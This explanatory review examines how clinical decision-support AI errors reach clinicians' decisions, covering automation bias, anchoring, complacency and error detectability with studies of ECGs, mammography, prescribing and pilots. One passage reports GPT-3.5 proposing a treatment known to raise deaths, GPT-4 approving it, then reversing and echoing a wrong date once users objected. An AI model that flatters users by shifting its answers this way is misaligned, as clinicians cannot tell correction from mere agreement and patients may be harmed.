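# How errors in clinical decision-support AI pass into clinicians' decisions

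## What decision support is, and the argument that it adds errors of its own

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians about a patient and leaves the final decision to them. One of its oldest forms is in the electrocardiogram (ECG) machine, which records the heart's electrical activity and prints a proposed diagnosis. A 74-year-old woman with high blood pressure had an ECG at a routine checkup, and the printout wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. She had no symptoms, but her physician accepted the reading and started her on beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. She became lethargic and was referred to a cardiology clinic. *Rhythmic chaos* (Wang, Seow and colleagues, 2017) reports that cardiologists often receive referrals of this kind, and that some of the patients may already be taking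 anticoagulants (blood thinners) they do not need.

In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) reviewed ECGs recorded at 31 primary care centres in one Swedish region in the first half of 2016. The computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that calls for the same anticoagulants, in 988 adults. Expert readers found the computer wrong in 89 of them. The records of 77 of those patients included the primary care doctor's own interpretation, and the doctor had corrected the computer in 41 cases and accepted the error in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants for a rhythm they did not have, though the records show no major bleeds among them. In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis each time.

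The usual safety claim for decision support is that the software only advises, and a trained doctor checks the advice and stops its mistakes. In the Swedish centres, doctors stopped a little over half of them. The argument against the claim is that wrong advice can not only get past the check but also produce errors the clinician would not have made alone, because advice works by changing the clinician's judgement.

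### The forms that advice takes

A blood analyser or a heart monitor supplies a measurement, and the clinician works out what it means. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, distinguishes such instruments from software that supplies the interpretation itself, which then directly enters the clinician's reasoning.

| Form | What the clinician sees | What the clinician does with it |
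|---|---|---|
| Alert | A warning in the middle of other work, for example that two drugs on the chart interact | Changes the order, or dismisses the warning and carries on |
| Mark on an image | A box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram or a colonoscopy video (computer-aided detection, or CAD) | Looks at the spot again and decides whether it matters |
| Risk score | A number or colour band, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Decides whether the score is high enough to examine, test or treat |
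| Ranked diagnosis | A list of candidate diseases, often with percentages | Compares the list with their own suspicions, then settles on one or orders a test |
| Treatment recommendation | A drug, a dose or a radiation plan | Accepts, adjusts or rejects it |
| Free-text answer | A few paragraphs in reply to a typed question, from a large language model (an AI system that produces text) | Reads it, perhaps opens the references, and applies it to the patient |
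| Drafted note | A finished-looking visit note, discharge instruction or letter | Edits it and signs |

Older decision-support systems follow rules written by people. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, write that these systems have had their greatest effect in safe prescribing, where they behave predictably and usually reduce errors. Rules worked poorly for diagnosis, which draws on too many kinds of information, and most newer diagnostic software instead learns patterns from large sets of examples. This made the software more accurate but less transparent, since a pharmacist can read a rule about two drugs but nobody can look inside a neural network and see why it scored a mole as malignant.

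The absence of a warning also works as advice. When software that marks suspicious spots leaves an image unmarked, or a prescription triggers no alert, the clinician has some reason to think that nothing is wrong. That inference is usually sound.

### The argument in four steps

The argument starts from the undisputed fact that the machine is sometimes wrong. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, expect hospitals to bring in an advisory system once it makes fewer errors than clinicians do, but such a system could still make many. The error rate depends heavily on what one counts. In the Swedish study, 7% of the computer's calls of atrial fibrillation and 34% of its calls of flutter were false. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* gives a higher figure, about 39% of readings in 526 patients, but that comparison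 covered many kinds of abnormality and included findings the computer had missed as well as those it had wrongly reported.

Software that learns from examples can also fail without visible signs. Challen and colleagues write that when patients or equipment differ from those in the training data, the system may keep producing confident predictions that are no longer accurate. One program for reading eye scans worked well with images from one scanner but not with those from another, so its developers had to add a step that made the images comparable.

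Next, the machine's output shifts the clinician's judgement. It can improve decisions only by changing them, but wrong advice influences them too. In a randomised trial that Lindow and colleagues summarise, doctors read ECGs less accurately when shown a wrong computer reading than when shown none. People who teach ECG reading take this effect for granted. *ECG Computer interpretation errors* (McLaren, 2022), a set of teaching cases for emergency doctors, includes an expert's advice that non-experts should first cover up the computer's report.

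Third, the clinician does not always notice the error. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. After taking the history, examining the patient and gathering the test results, she consults an AI system, as the department's guideline requires. She believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition B and 11% for everything else, with a treatment for each. Condition A fits the symptoms reasonably well, so she treats for it. But the patient has condition E, one of the unlikely ones, and the treatment for A is dangerous for patients with E.

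It is hard to say what she should have done differently. The advice was plausible and she had good grounds to trust its source. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling it would have felt much like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. They allow that a clinician who acts on obviously flawed advice may be negligent, but argue that even a conscientious one will predictably act on wrong advice in some circumstances. They do not dwell on what the 76% implies. If it is accurate, about one in four patients with that result has something other than A, so the system's leading suggestion can be wrong even when the system is working properly.

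The conclusion drawn from these three is that some decisions are wrong that would have been right without the machine's advice. This also requires that clinicians could have got at least some of those cases right alone. If a computer misread only tracings that doctors also misread, its errors would add nothing to theirs. Lindow and colleagues say that several of the false readings in their study were hard to spot, and that primary care doctors cannot be expected to have deep skill with ECGs. Some of the doctors who accepted the 36 errors would therefore have read the tracing correctly without the printout, while others would have made the same mistake. The study can't be used to separate the two groups, because nobody gave comparable doctors the tracings without the printout.

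### Errors the machine causes and errors it fails to prevent

Sorting that mixture requires knowing, for each case, whether the clinician would have been right without the advice and whether the clinician was right with it.

| | Right with advice | Wrong with advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right unaided** | The advice made no difference to the result | **Machine-induced error** |
| **Wrong unaided** | The advice corrected an error | An error the machine failed to prevent |

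A machine-induced error is a wrong decision that a clinician makes with the machine's advice but would have got right without it. If the clinician would have been wrong anyway, the patient's record looks the same, with a wrong printout and a wrong diagnosis, but removing the software would have changed nothing for that patient. Critics who count every accepted machine error as harm done by the machine therefore overstate the harm. Nor does a rise in overall accuracy, which defenders cite, prove that no harm occurred.

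Some invented figures show why that proof fails. Suppose clinicians get 80 of 100 cases right unaided and 86 right with a tool. The tool may have corrected eight errors and induced two, or corrected sixteen and induced ten. The net gain is six cases either way, because it reflects only the difference between corrected and induced errors. But in the second scenario, ten patients received wrong decisions they would have avoided without the tool.

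Nobody can observe one clinician deciding about one patient both with and without the advice at the same moment, because a person who has seen the advice cannot unsee it. Researchers instead compare similar clinicians with and without the tool, or record a clinician's decision before revealing the advice. Ordinary patient records allow neither method, which limits what a study like the Swedish one can establish about cause.

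### Commission and omission

One of the two kinds of error involving decision support is the error of commission, in which a clinician does something wrong because the machine advised it. For example, a doctor might prescribe an anticoagulant because the printout lists atrial fibrillation, when the patient only has extra heartbeats. The drug exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding without the atrial fibrillation-related stroke risk it is meant to reduce. Lindow and colleagues add that a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient, so doctors may still be treating the nonexistent atrial fibrillation years later.

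An error of omission is a failure to notice or do something because the machine did not prompt it. One of McLaren's cases seems to fit this definition. A previously healthy 50-year-old developed chest pain on exertion and went to a family doctor, then to an emergency department. The ECG showed signs of a blocked coronary artery, but the computer labelled it "normal" and the department missed the blockage. Staff observed the patient and repeated blood tests while evidence of heart damage mounted. Doctors reopened the artery 22 hours after the patient arrived, by which time the heart had lost some of its pumping strength.

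McLaren does not claim that the label caused the miss. The signs were subtle, and a doctor with no printout might have overlooked them too. The cause is also uncertain in a larger study that McLaren cites, of patients for whom emergency departments had activated the heart attack team. The computer had failed to flag 44.6% of the first ECGs as the type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, and doctors took longer to activate the team for those patients. The missing flag may have reassured the doctors, but those ECGs were probably also harder to read. This problem arises more often with errors of omission than with errors of commission because, unlike a needless prescription, a test that nobody thought of leaves no entry in the record.

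### How many clinicians use it

The American Medical Association (AMA), a US professional body for doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The press release, AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), reports that 81% use AI in their practices. But the full report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), describes the 81% as "awareness or use". It includes 72% who had brought at least one AI tool into their own practice, up from 48% in 2024, and 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Fewer physicians used AI for help with a diagnosis (17%) than to summarise research and standards of care (39%) or to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%).

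Usage logs suggest faster growth in one of these forms, the free-text answer. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' typed questions. Its monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the study's co-authors work for the company. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% of the 2,757 doctors and nurses surveyed by the publisher Elsevier in 118 countries used an AI tool for work.

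Surveys about "AI" probably undercount the use of decision support as a whole. Almost every primary care centre in Sweden had computer-read ECGs at the time of Lindow and colleagues' study. A doctor who has relied on such printouts for twenty years may not think of them when answering a questionnaire about AI.

### Three questions for the evidence

Testing whether wrong advice does harm means looking for machine-induced errors, which requires comparing clinicians who saw the advice with clinicians who judged the same cases without it.

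In the Swedish records, doctors corrected 41 of 77 errors in the advice they were given. A detection rate, whether high or low, does not by itself show whether the advice caused harm. Without the advice, a doctor who let a wrong reading stand might have reached the same diagnosis or might have avoided the error.

Whether a decision-support tool helps or harms on balance depends on all the cases, including the many in which it is right. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard double reading, with no rise in false alarms large enough to offset the gain. Sánchez also reports that in smaller reading experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A screening programme can find more cancers overall even if wrong AI suggestions lead some radiologists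 to miss cancers they would otherwise have caught, and a trial that counts only the total cannot show how many were missed this way.

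## Why advice changes a judgement when the clinician keeps the final say

Decision support must change some clinicians' decisions to be worth having. If a diagnostic program never changed a decision, its mistakes would harm nobody, but its correct answers would offer no benefit beyond some reassurance. Right and wrong answers change decisions in the same way. In both cases, the clinician reads the answer, gives it some weight and moves towards it. Having the final say allows her to keep her original judgement, but does not help her recognise when she should.

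Experiments show that AI advice can make people's judgements more or less accurate. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 85 people sorted tissue samples with advice from a biased AI and 84 sorted them without it. On the ten samples for which the AI's advice was wrong, the advised group made 2.21 errors on average and the unaided group made 0.69. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly raised the chance of a right decision and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the baseline. According to *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, physicians in another study accepted correct suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. This suggests a tendency to accept advice, not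 an ability to tell good suggestions from bad, because a physician who accepted every suggestion would produce the same pattern.

### Taking only the good advice

To follow the machine's advice every time it is right and never when it is wrong, a clinician would have to know in each case whether the machine's answer or her own was correct. She would then already have the diagnosis and would not need the advice.

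But recognising an answer is often easier than finding it. A radiologist who has overlooked a small nodule may see it at once when software draws a box around it, and a physician who has forgotten about a rare disease may recognise it in a list. In these cases the advice directs the clinician to evidence she can judge for herself, and a false suggestion may lead only to a second look. How much this helps depends on how much work the check takes.

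Having the final say does little to help a clinician who is given only a risk score. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that some recommendations rest on calculations too complex for anyone to assess in the time a clinic allows. They call it "decision substitution" when a clinician adopts the output of such a product, even if the vendor markets it as decision support.

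A clinician may still be able to reject wrong advice if she has information the program lacks. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends discharge with physiotherapy at home for a patient who cannot walk on level ground and whose building has stairs at the entrance and inside. A nurse who knows about the stairs can overrule the program without understanding how it works. A doctor reading an ECG has less opportunity to do this, since the computer analyses the same tracing she reads.

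Knowing how often an AI is wrong helps a clinician less than one might expect. A 6% error rate is a reason to be cautious in every case, but it doesn't give her a reason to reject any particular recommendation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified items with an AI's help. Researchers stated the AI's error rate in the first experiment and warned only that it could be wrong in the second. Both messages made participants less likely to follow its bad recommendations. In the third, a general warning did not stop participants from following wrong suggestions while the AI was advising them, though they copied its errors less when they decided alone. This AI kept making the same systematic mistake, which a person who has been warned has some chance of spotting. Scattered mistakes would presumably be harder to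 catch.

### Starting from the machine's answer

People who have seen one possible answer tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In the example imagined by Holm and colleagues, the system tells a junior doctor that condition A has a 76% likelihood, but the patient actually has condition E. Once she sees the figure, she stops asking what the patient has and starts asking whether anything rules out A. She counts each finding that fits A in its favour, even if it fits E just as well, and stops looking once A seems good enough. If she had listed possible diagnoses before seeing the figure, she might have included E.

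In a brief on AI and diagnostic safety, AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may be less likely to consider uncommon alternatives after a plausible suggestion. The brief also lists confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. Advice can therefore do harm without changing anyone's mind. If a doctor has a wrong hunch and the AI's suggestion matches it, she may skip the blood test that would have revealed the mistake.

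A mark on an image affects where the reader looks, before she weighs any evidence. She studies the marked area and decides whether it matters, which may leave less time for the rest of the image. She checks unmarked areas more quickly because the software seems to have covered them already. If a tumour is in one of those areas, she may never weigh the evidence for it. Her authority to overrule the software then doesn't help, because nothing has prompted her to use it.

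### A shorter search, and the cockpit experiments

The third mechanism is a shorter search for evidence. A doctor who would have compared an old ECG with the new one, or measured the intervals by hand, reads the printout and stops there. Researchers who studied pilots named this habit automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, define it as errors that come from using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is tempting because it saves effort and usually gives the right answer. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that contrary evidence must have been available. Under this condition, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction that no instrument contradicts has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

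Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 1992, in which pilots in a simulator received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid on the same simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events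 in all.

Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and indicated what to press. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and was wrong about six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so anyone who checked the map and gauges could have caught every error.

| Events | Average correct responses with the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
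|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka does not separately report how the unaided students did on the events with wrong instructions, but subtracting their other scores from their total leaves about six, so they got nearly all of them right. On average, the aid led each student to lose about six correct responses and gain about eleven.

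In Skitka's figures, the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, while the unaided students did better on the events where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided students outperformed the others, without limiting this to the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the experiment as cause for alarm about cockpit design. An airline deciding whether to fit such an aid would also need the overall result, in the bottom row of the table.

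Overestimating the aid does not explain the errors. The students thought it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, and nearly all of them remembered that the gauges were completely reliable and the aid was not. They had either not looked at the gauges or looked and discounted them. Skitka tested these two explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. They made 18 choices, with the reliability of each source stated. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but most followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students averaged −0.01 on a version about a car's warning system.

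So people used the contrary evidence when it was in front of them, which suggests that the students in the flight task had not looked at it. But a written scenario has no joystick or time pressure, and a student dealing with both might have seen the gauges and discounted them. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which she sees it and follows the machine anyway. If a safety claim rests on the clinician's check, that check does not happen under weak bias, and happens but fails under strong bias.

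In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that errors did not fall when students were told to verify everything, when the word "Verify" appeared beside each message, or when a second crew member was present. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand did reduce how often students followed wrong instructions: they followed 2.59 of six on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It did not change how many events they missed when the aid gave no alert.

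### Complacency after a run of correct outputs

A clinician may check every output of a new tool at first. After dozens of correct outputs, checking seems less worthwhile, so she spends the time on other patients and is no longer looking for mistakes when the tool makes one. This complacency grows as the tool becomes more accurate. AHRQ warns that if AI models rarely err, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors that remain. Some experimenters deliberately create these conditions. In one mammogram study that Sánchez reviews, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility before the wrong ones began.

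Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and explained them together by how people distribute their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with monitoring the machine for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. On this account, a clinician can miss the machine's errors without thinking it infallible, simply because she has something else to do, as Skitka's students had with the joystick.

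Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, such as looking for cancer on a scan or reading a computer-interpreted ECG. Anchoring could explain some of that, since it does not require distraction. The evidence on the effect of runs of correct outputs is also mixed. In an experiment described in the Alzheimer's review, changing the order of right and wrong suggestions did not change physicians' readiness to accept later ones. But such an experiment can hardly reproduce years of working with a tool that is nearly always right.

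### When deferring is the right choice

Even a clinician who reasons perfectly will sometimes follow wrong advice, so deference is not always a lapse caused by anchoring or complacency. Suppose she gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a certain disease. If her estimates are sound, 30 of them have it. Working alone, she considers the disease unlikely in every case, so she diagnoses nobody with it and is wrong about those 30.

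Now give her a program that flags 90% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who do not. It flags 27 of the 30 sick patients and 7 of the 70 healthy ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds she started with by the strength of the evidence:

(30 / 70) × (90% / 10%) = 27 / 7

Odds of 27 to 7 are a probability of 79%, so she should change her mind about all 34 flagged patients. If she does, her errors fall from 30 to ten: the three sick patients the program missed and the seven healthy ones it flagged. Her errors about those seven are machine-induced, because she would have been right about them unaided, but they involve no mistake in her reasoning.

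The calculation assumes that she knows how accurate the program is on patients like hers, and that its errors are unrelated to the evidence behind her own estimate. If a blurred tracing has misled them both, the flag should change her estimate less. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a cruder method of adding the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescaling the result, which in effect averages them. If the junior doctor had given condition A 20% before she saw the system's 76%, she would end up at 48%. Averaging suits equally accurate estimates, so a clinician who knows that the system is more accurate than she is should usually move further towards its figure.

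In 2020 the philosopher Thomas Grote and the data scientist Philipp Berens drew on the debate about peer disagreement, which concerns what two equally competent people should believe when they reach different conclusions. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes the question they raised: "how much weight should the clinician assign to the algorithm's diagnosis?" *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, notes that experienced physicians who disagree explain their reasoning to each other and so may detect errors and blind spots. If only one of them has noticed that the patient takes digoxin, a heart drug that alters the ECG, she has a good reason to keep to her judgement. A program that gives only a percentage cannot supply such a reason, so the clinician has to rely on its track record, which is the same whether the program is right or wrong about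 this patient.

A large language model can answer a clinician's questions, but its answers may not help her decide. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, asked GPT-3.5 how to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. Its plan included starting HIV drugs within two weeks, which a randomised trial had found to increase deaths. They showed the plan to GPT-4, which approved it and cited World Health Organization guidelines when they asked for references. When they brought up the trial, GPT-4 reversed its answer and repeated the wrong publication year they had given. Both models are long out of date, but the difficulty would remain with any model that changes its answer whenever the user objects, because the clinician could not tell a justified correction from mere agreement.

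### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

In 2026 Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the term "automation bias" in a reply to Qazi and colleagues' trial of faulty language-model advice. They argued that incorrect information from a human colleague misleads in the same way.

Much of the evidence above is compatible with their view. A first answer can act as an anchor whoever gives it, and Bayes' rule applies to any source with a known accuracy. People can also become less vigilant when they share a task with other people. Skitka cites an experiment on detecting brief flashes on a screen, in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The word "bias" is also open to question. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a philosophical account that defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness, and the clinician who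 wrongly diagnosed seven healthy patients had not departed from any standard of reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that people treat advice from machines differently from advice from people, though they don't always trust it more. Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid it even when it outperforms human judgement. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which participants trusted health information written by language models more than information written by people, yet rated text labelled as human-made more reliable than text labelled as AI-made. If clinicians respond similarly, fluent wording would increase the influence of a machine's advice, and labelling the advice as AI-made would reduce it.

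Researchers could separate the two views by giving two groups of clinicians identical advice, some of it wrong, and telling one group that it came from a machine and the other that it came from a colleague. A third group would get no advice. Gaube and colleagues have compared these two labels on advice about chest X-rays. If wrong advice caused equally many errors under both labels, the label would not be the cause. That experiment would still not test complacency. A colleague usually gives an opinion on request about one patient, whereas software may comment on every patient for years. A fair test would give the supposed colleague a record as long and accurate as the software's. To compare errors of omission, it would also have to let participants believe that the colleague was watching every case.

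Even if Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, wrong advice still does harm, and an error it causes is machine-induced whatever the clinician's reason for following it. But the remedy would change. If clinicians are equally exposed to a confident consultant, teaching them to be wary of computers in particular would not address the underlying problem. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a 2026 editorial in which Rodman and Zwaan propose testing whether clinician and AI together perform better than human reasoning alone. Skitka's students with the aid would have passed that test even though they followed most of its wrong instructions.

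Even if a clinician responds identically to a colleague and a computer, an error in the computer's program can put more patients at risk. A program that misreads a certain pattern can print the same wrong reading in every clinic that uses it, whereas a cardiologist with the same fault misleads the doctors who consult him.

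## Which machine errors can be noticed, and how to count the ones that are not

A clinician can overrule a wrong output only if she notices the error. An error's detectability is how likely she is to notice it with the information and time she has. This depends on the error as much as on the clinician, so her review may be a good safeguard against some kinds of error and almost useless against others.

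### What a clinician needs in order to notice

To catch an error, a clinician needs evidence that does not come from the machine, such as the original scan, a drug reference or the patient's account, and the time and attention to consult it. Because she can't recheck every output, she also needs a cue, something about the particular output that makes her suspect it.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, studied people who had the information and time to identify a dangerous drug but often had no alert pointing to it. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for written patient cases on a simulated system, without time pressure. Each case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient, and a built-in drug reference contained enough information to identify it. In some cases the software correctly flagged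 the dangerous drug. In others it failed to flag that drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, and in the rest the students worked without alerts.

Without alerts, students spent 34% of their time on a case reading the drug reference. With wrong alerts they spent 26.6%, and fewer of them opened the page on the dangerous drug. Those who skipped the page generally made more errors, but the researchers also describe "looking-but-not-seeing": even after opening the page, 35% of students without alerts and 46% of those with wrong alerts prescribed the drug.

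People can also check carefully but check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) in work outside medicine. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

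A clinician's own certainty is a poor cue for noticing errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They became more confident with the AI, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### From absurd outputs to shared mistakes

Absurd outputs are the easiest to catch, but few real errors are so obvious. If a program lists a ruptured ovarian cyst among the possible diagnoses for a man, the doctor can reject it from the patient's sex alone.

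Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, measured how the detection of errors varied with the kind of error. A first reader, either an AI or a radiologist, marked suspicious spots on the mammograms of 220 women. A second reader, always a radiologist, then saw the marks and could accept them, remove them or add others. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits that are usually harmless), 46% of those on microcalcifications (tiny specks that are sometimes an early sign of cancer) and 21% of those on benign masses.

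A false mark on a mass is plausible, and therefore hard to reject, because 68 of the 95 cancers in the study appeared as masses. A wrong diagnosis can be plausible in the same way. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a patient who seems to have uncomplicated pneumonia but is showing the first subtle signs of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. If a program suggests pneumonia, the doctor will find that the symptoms fit. A scan for clots could reveal the mistake, but the suggestion gives her less reason to order one.

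Even a clinician who suspects an error may not act on it. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) imagine an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. His own examination gives him clear reason to doubt the tool. But to override it, he must document his reasons and reassure the patient, and he may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right, so ordering an unnecessary biopsy may feel safer.

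Omissions are harder to notice than false alarms because the output contains nothing to examine. In the mammography study, second readers corrected a first reader's false alarm in 193 of 394 readings, but found a cancer the first reader had missed in only 20 of 52. These figures combine AI and human first readers, and a cancer that one reader missed was probably difficult for the next one too.

A good record of negative results can make a missed finding even harder to notice. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a sample of 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department, four of which showed a pneumothorax, or air around the lung. The AI found three of the four. Its negative results were right 99.7% of the time, but pneumothorax was so rare in this sample that a program that never flagged anything would have been right 98.8% of the time.

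Radiologists catch many AI omissions when they read the whole image anyway. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull, AI services missed 45 haemorrhages on CT scans. Radiologists who had both the scans and the AI's results missed 12, so they caught at least 33 of the AI's misses. They also rejected at least 289 of its 293 false alarms. The comparison did not include radiologists working without the AI, so it cannot show whether the software contributed to any of the 12 misses.

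Even a careful check can miss an error caused by wrong input data. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, discusses "wrong blood in tube" errors, in which a tube labelled with one patient's name contains another patient's blood. Suppose a program recommends a potassium supplement because of such a sample. The recommendation is correct for the number the program received, and a doctor who checks it against the chart will find the same wrong number. To catch the error, she would have to notice that the result did not fit the previous one, or take a new sample. Missing data causes a similar problem. Challen and colleagues warn that a system may predict a low risk of disease when relevant data is absent, and that a clinician who sees no measure of the system's confidence may not realise how unreliable the prediction is.

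Other errors are concentrated in one group of patients. Challen and colleagues think a skin-cancer program trained on photographs of lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy may do worse in the general population. A family doctor who uses it sees one mole at a time, and each wrong result looks much like a right one. To see the pattern, she would need hundreds of results matched with later diagnoses, which she does not have.

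Specialists with access to the raw evidence can still catch some of these errors individually. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested fracture software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disorder that makes bones break easily. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed something. This count leaves out the AI's errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so we can't use it to work out what share of the AI's errors they caught.

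The hardest errors to notice are those the clinician would also make, because the machine's agreement looks like confirmation. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 51% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading and 3% said they trusted it when it did not. Radiologists who trust the AI only when it agrees with them are well protected against errors they can see for themselves, but they have little protection against errors they share with the software.

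When a doctor and a machine make the same error, the machine usually did not cause it. But it did if a matching ECG printout led the doctor to skip a consultation she would otherwise have sought, and the cardiologist would have corrected her. In the Swedish ECG study, cardiologists corrected every wrong reading that primary care doctors brought to them.

### The work of checking

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, proposed that verification complexity might explain why people over-rely on automation in some tasks and not in others. Verification complexity is roughly the amount of information a person must gather and combine to tell whether the machine is right. A pilot may be able to confirm a warning by reading one gauge, while a doctor confirming a diagnosis may have to go through the history, scans and test results, and then consider what else could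 produce the same findings.

"Automation bias and verification complexity: a systematic review" rated the tasks in 40 studies, six of them in health care. When people had only one task to do, those who showed automation bias were typically making a diagnosis that was hard to verify. This association is drawn from very different tasks, and few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

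The prescribing experiment shows how quickly the work of checking can grow. The simpler cases had three drugs and three facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result, which makes 12 possible conflicts: nine between a drug and a fact, and three between two drugs. The harder cases had eight drugs and nine facts, which makes 100 possible conflicts. Students spent 33.6% of their time on the drug reference in the simpler cases and only 19.5% in the harder ones.

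Yet the harder cases did not produce more automation bias. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, students missed it in 79% of the simpler cases and 75% of the harder ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simpler cases may have been complex enough to produce the full effect.

Before building a tool, designers can consider how much work it will take to check its output. *AI Mismatches* (2025) proposes rating ideas for AI products by how easily users can detect errors and how much effort it takes to mitigate them. An idea that scores badly on both needs other protections. In medicine, the time a tool saves also matters. If a doctor must repeat the whole assessment to be sure of the output, the tool saves her time only when she skips that check and relies on the machine.

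### Why people miss rare errors more often

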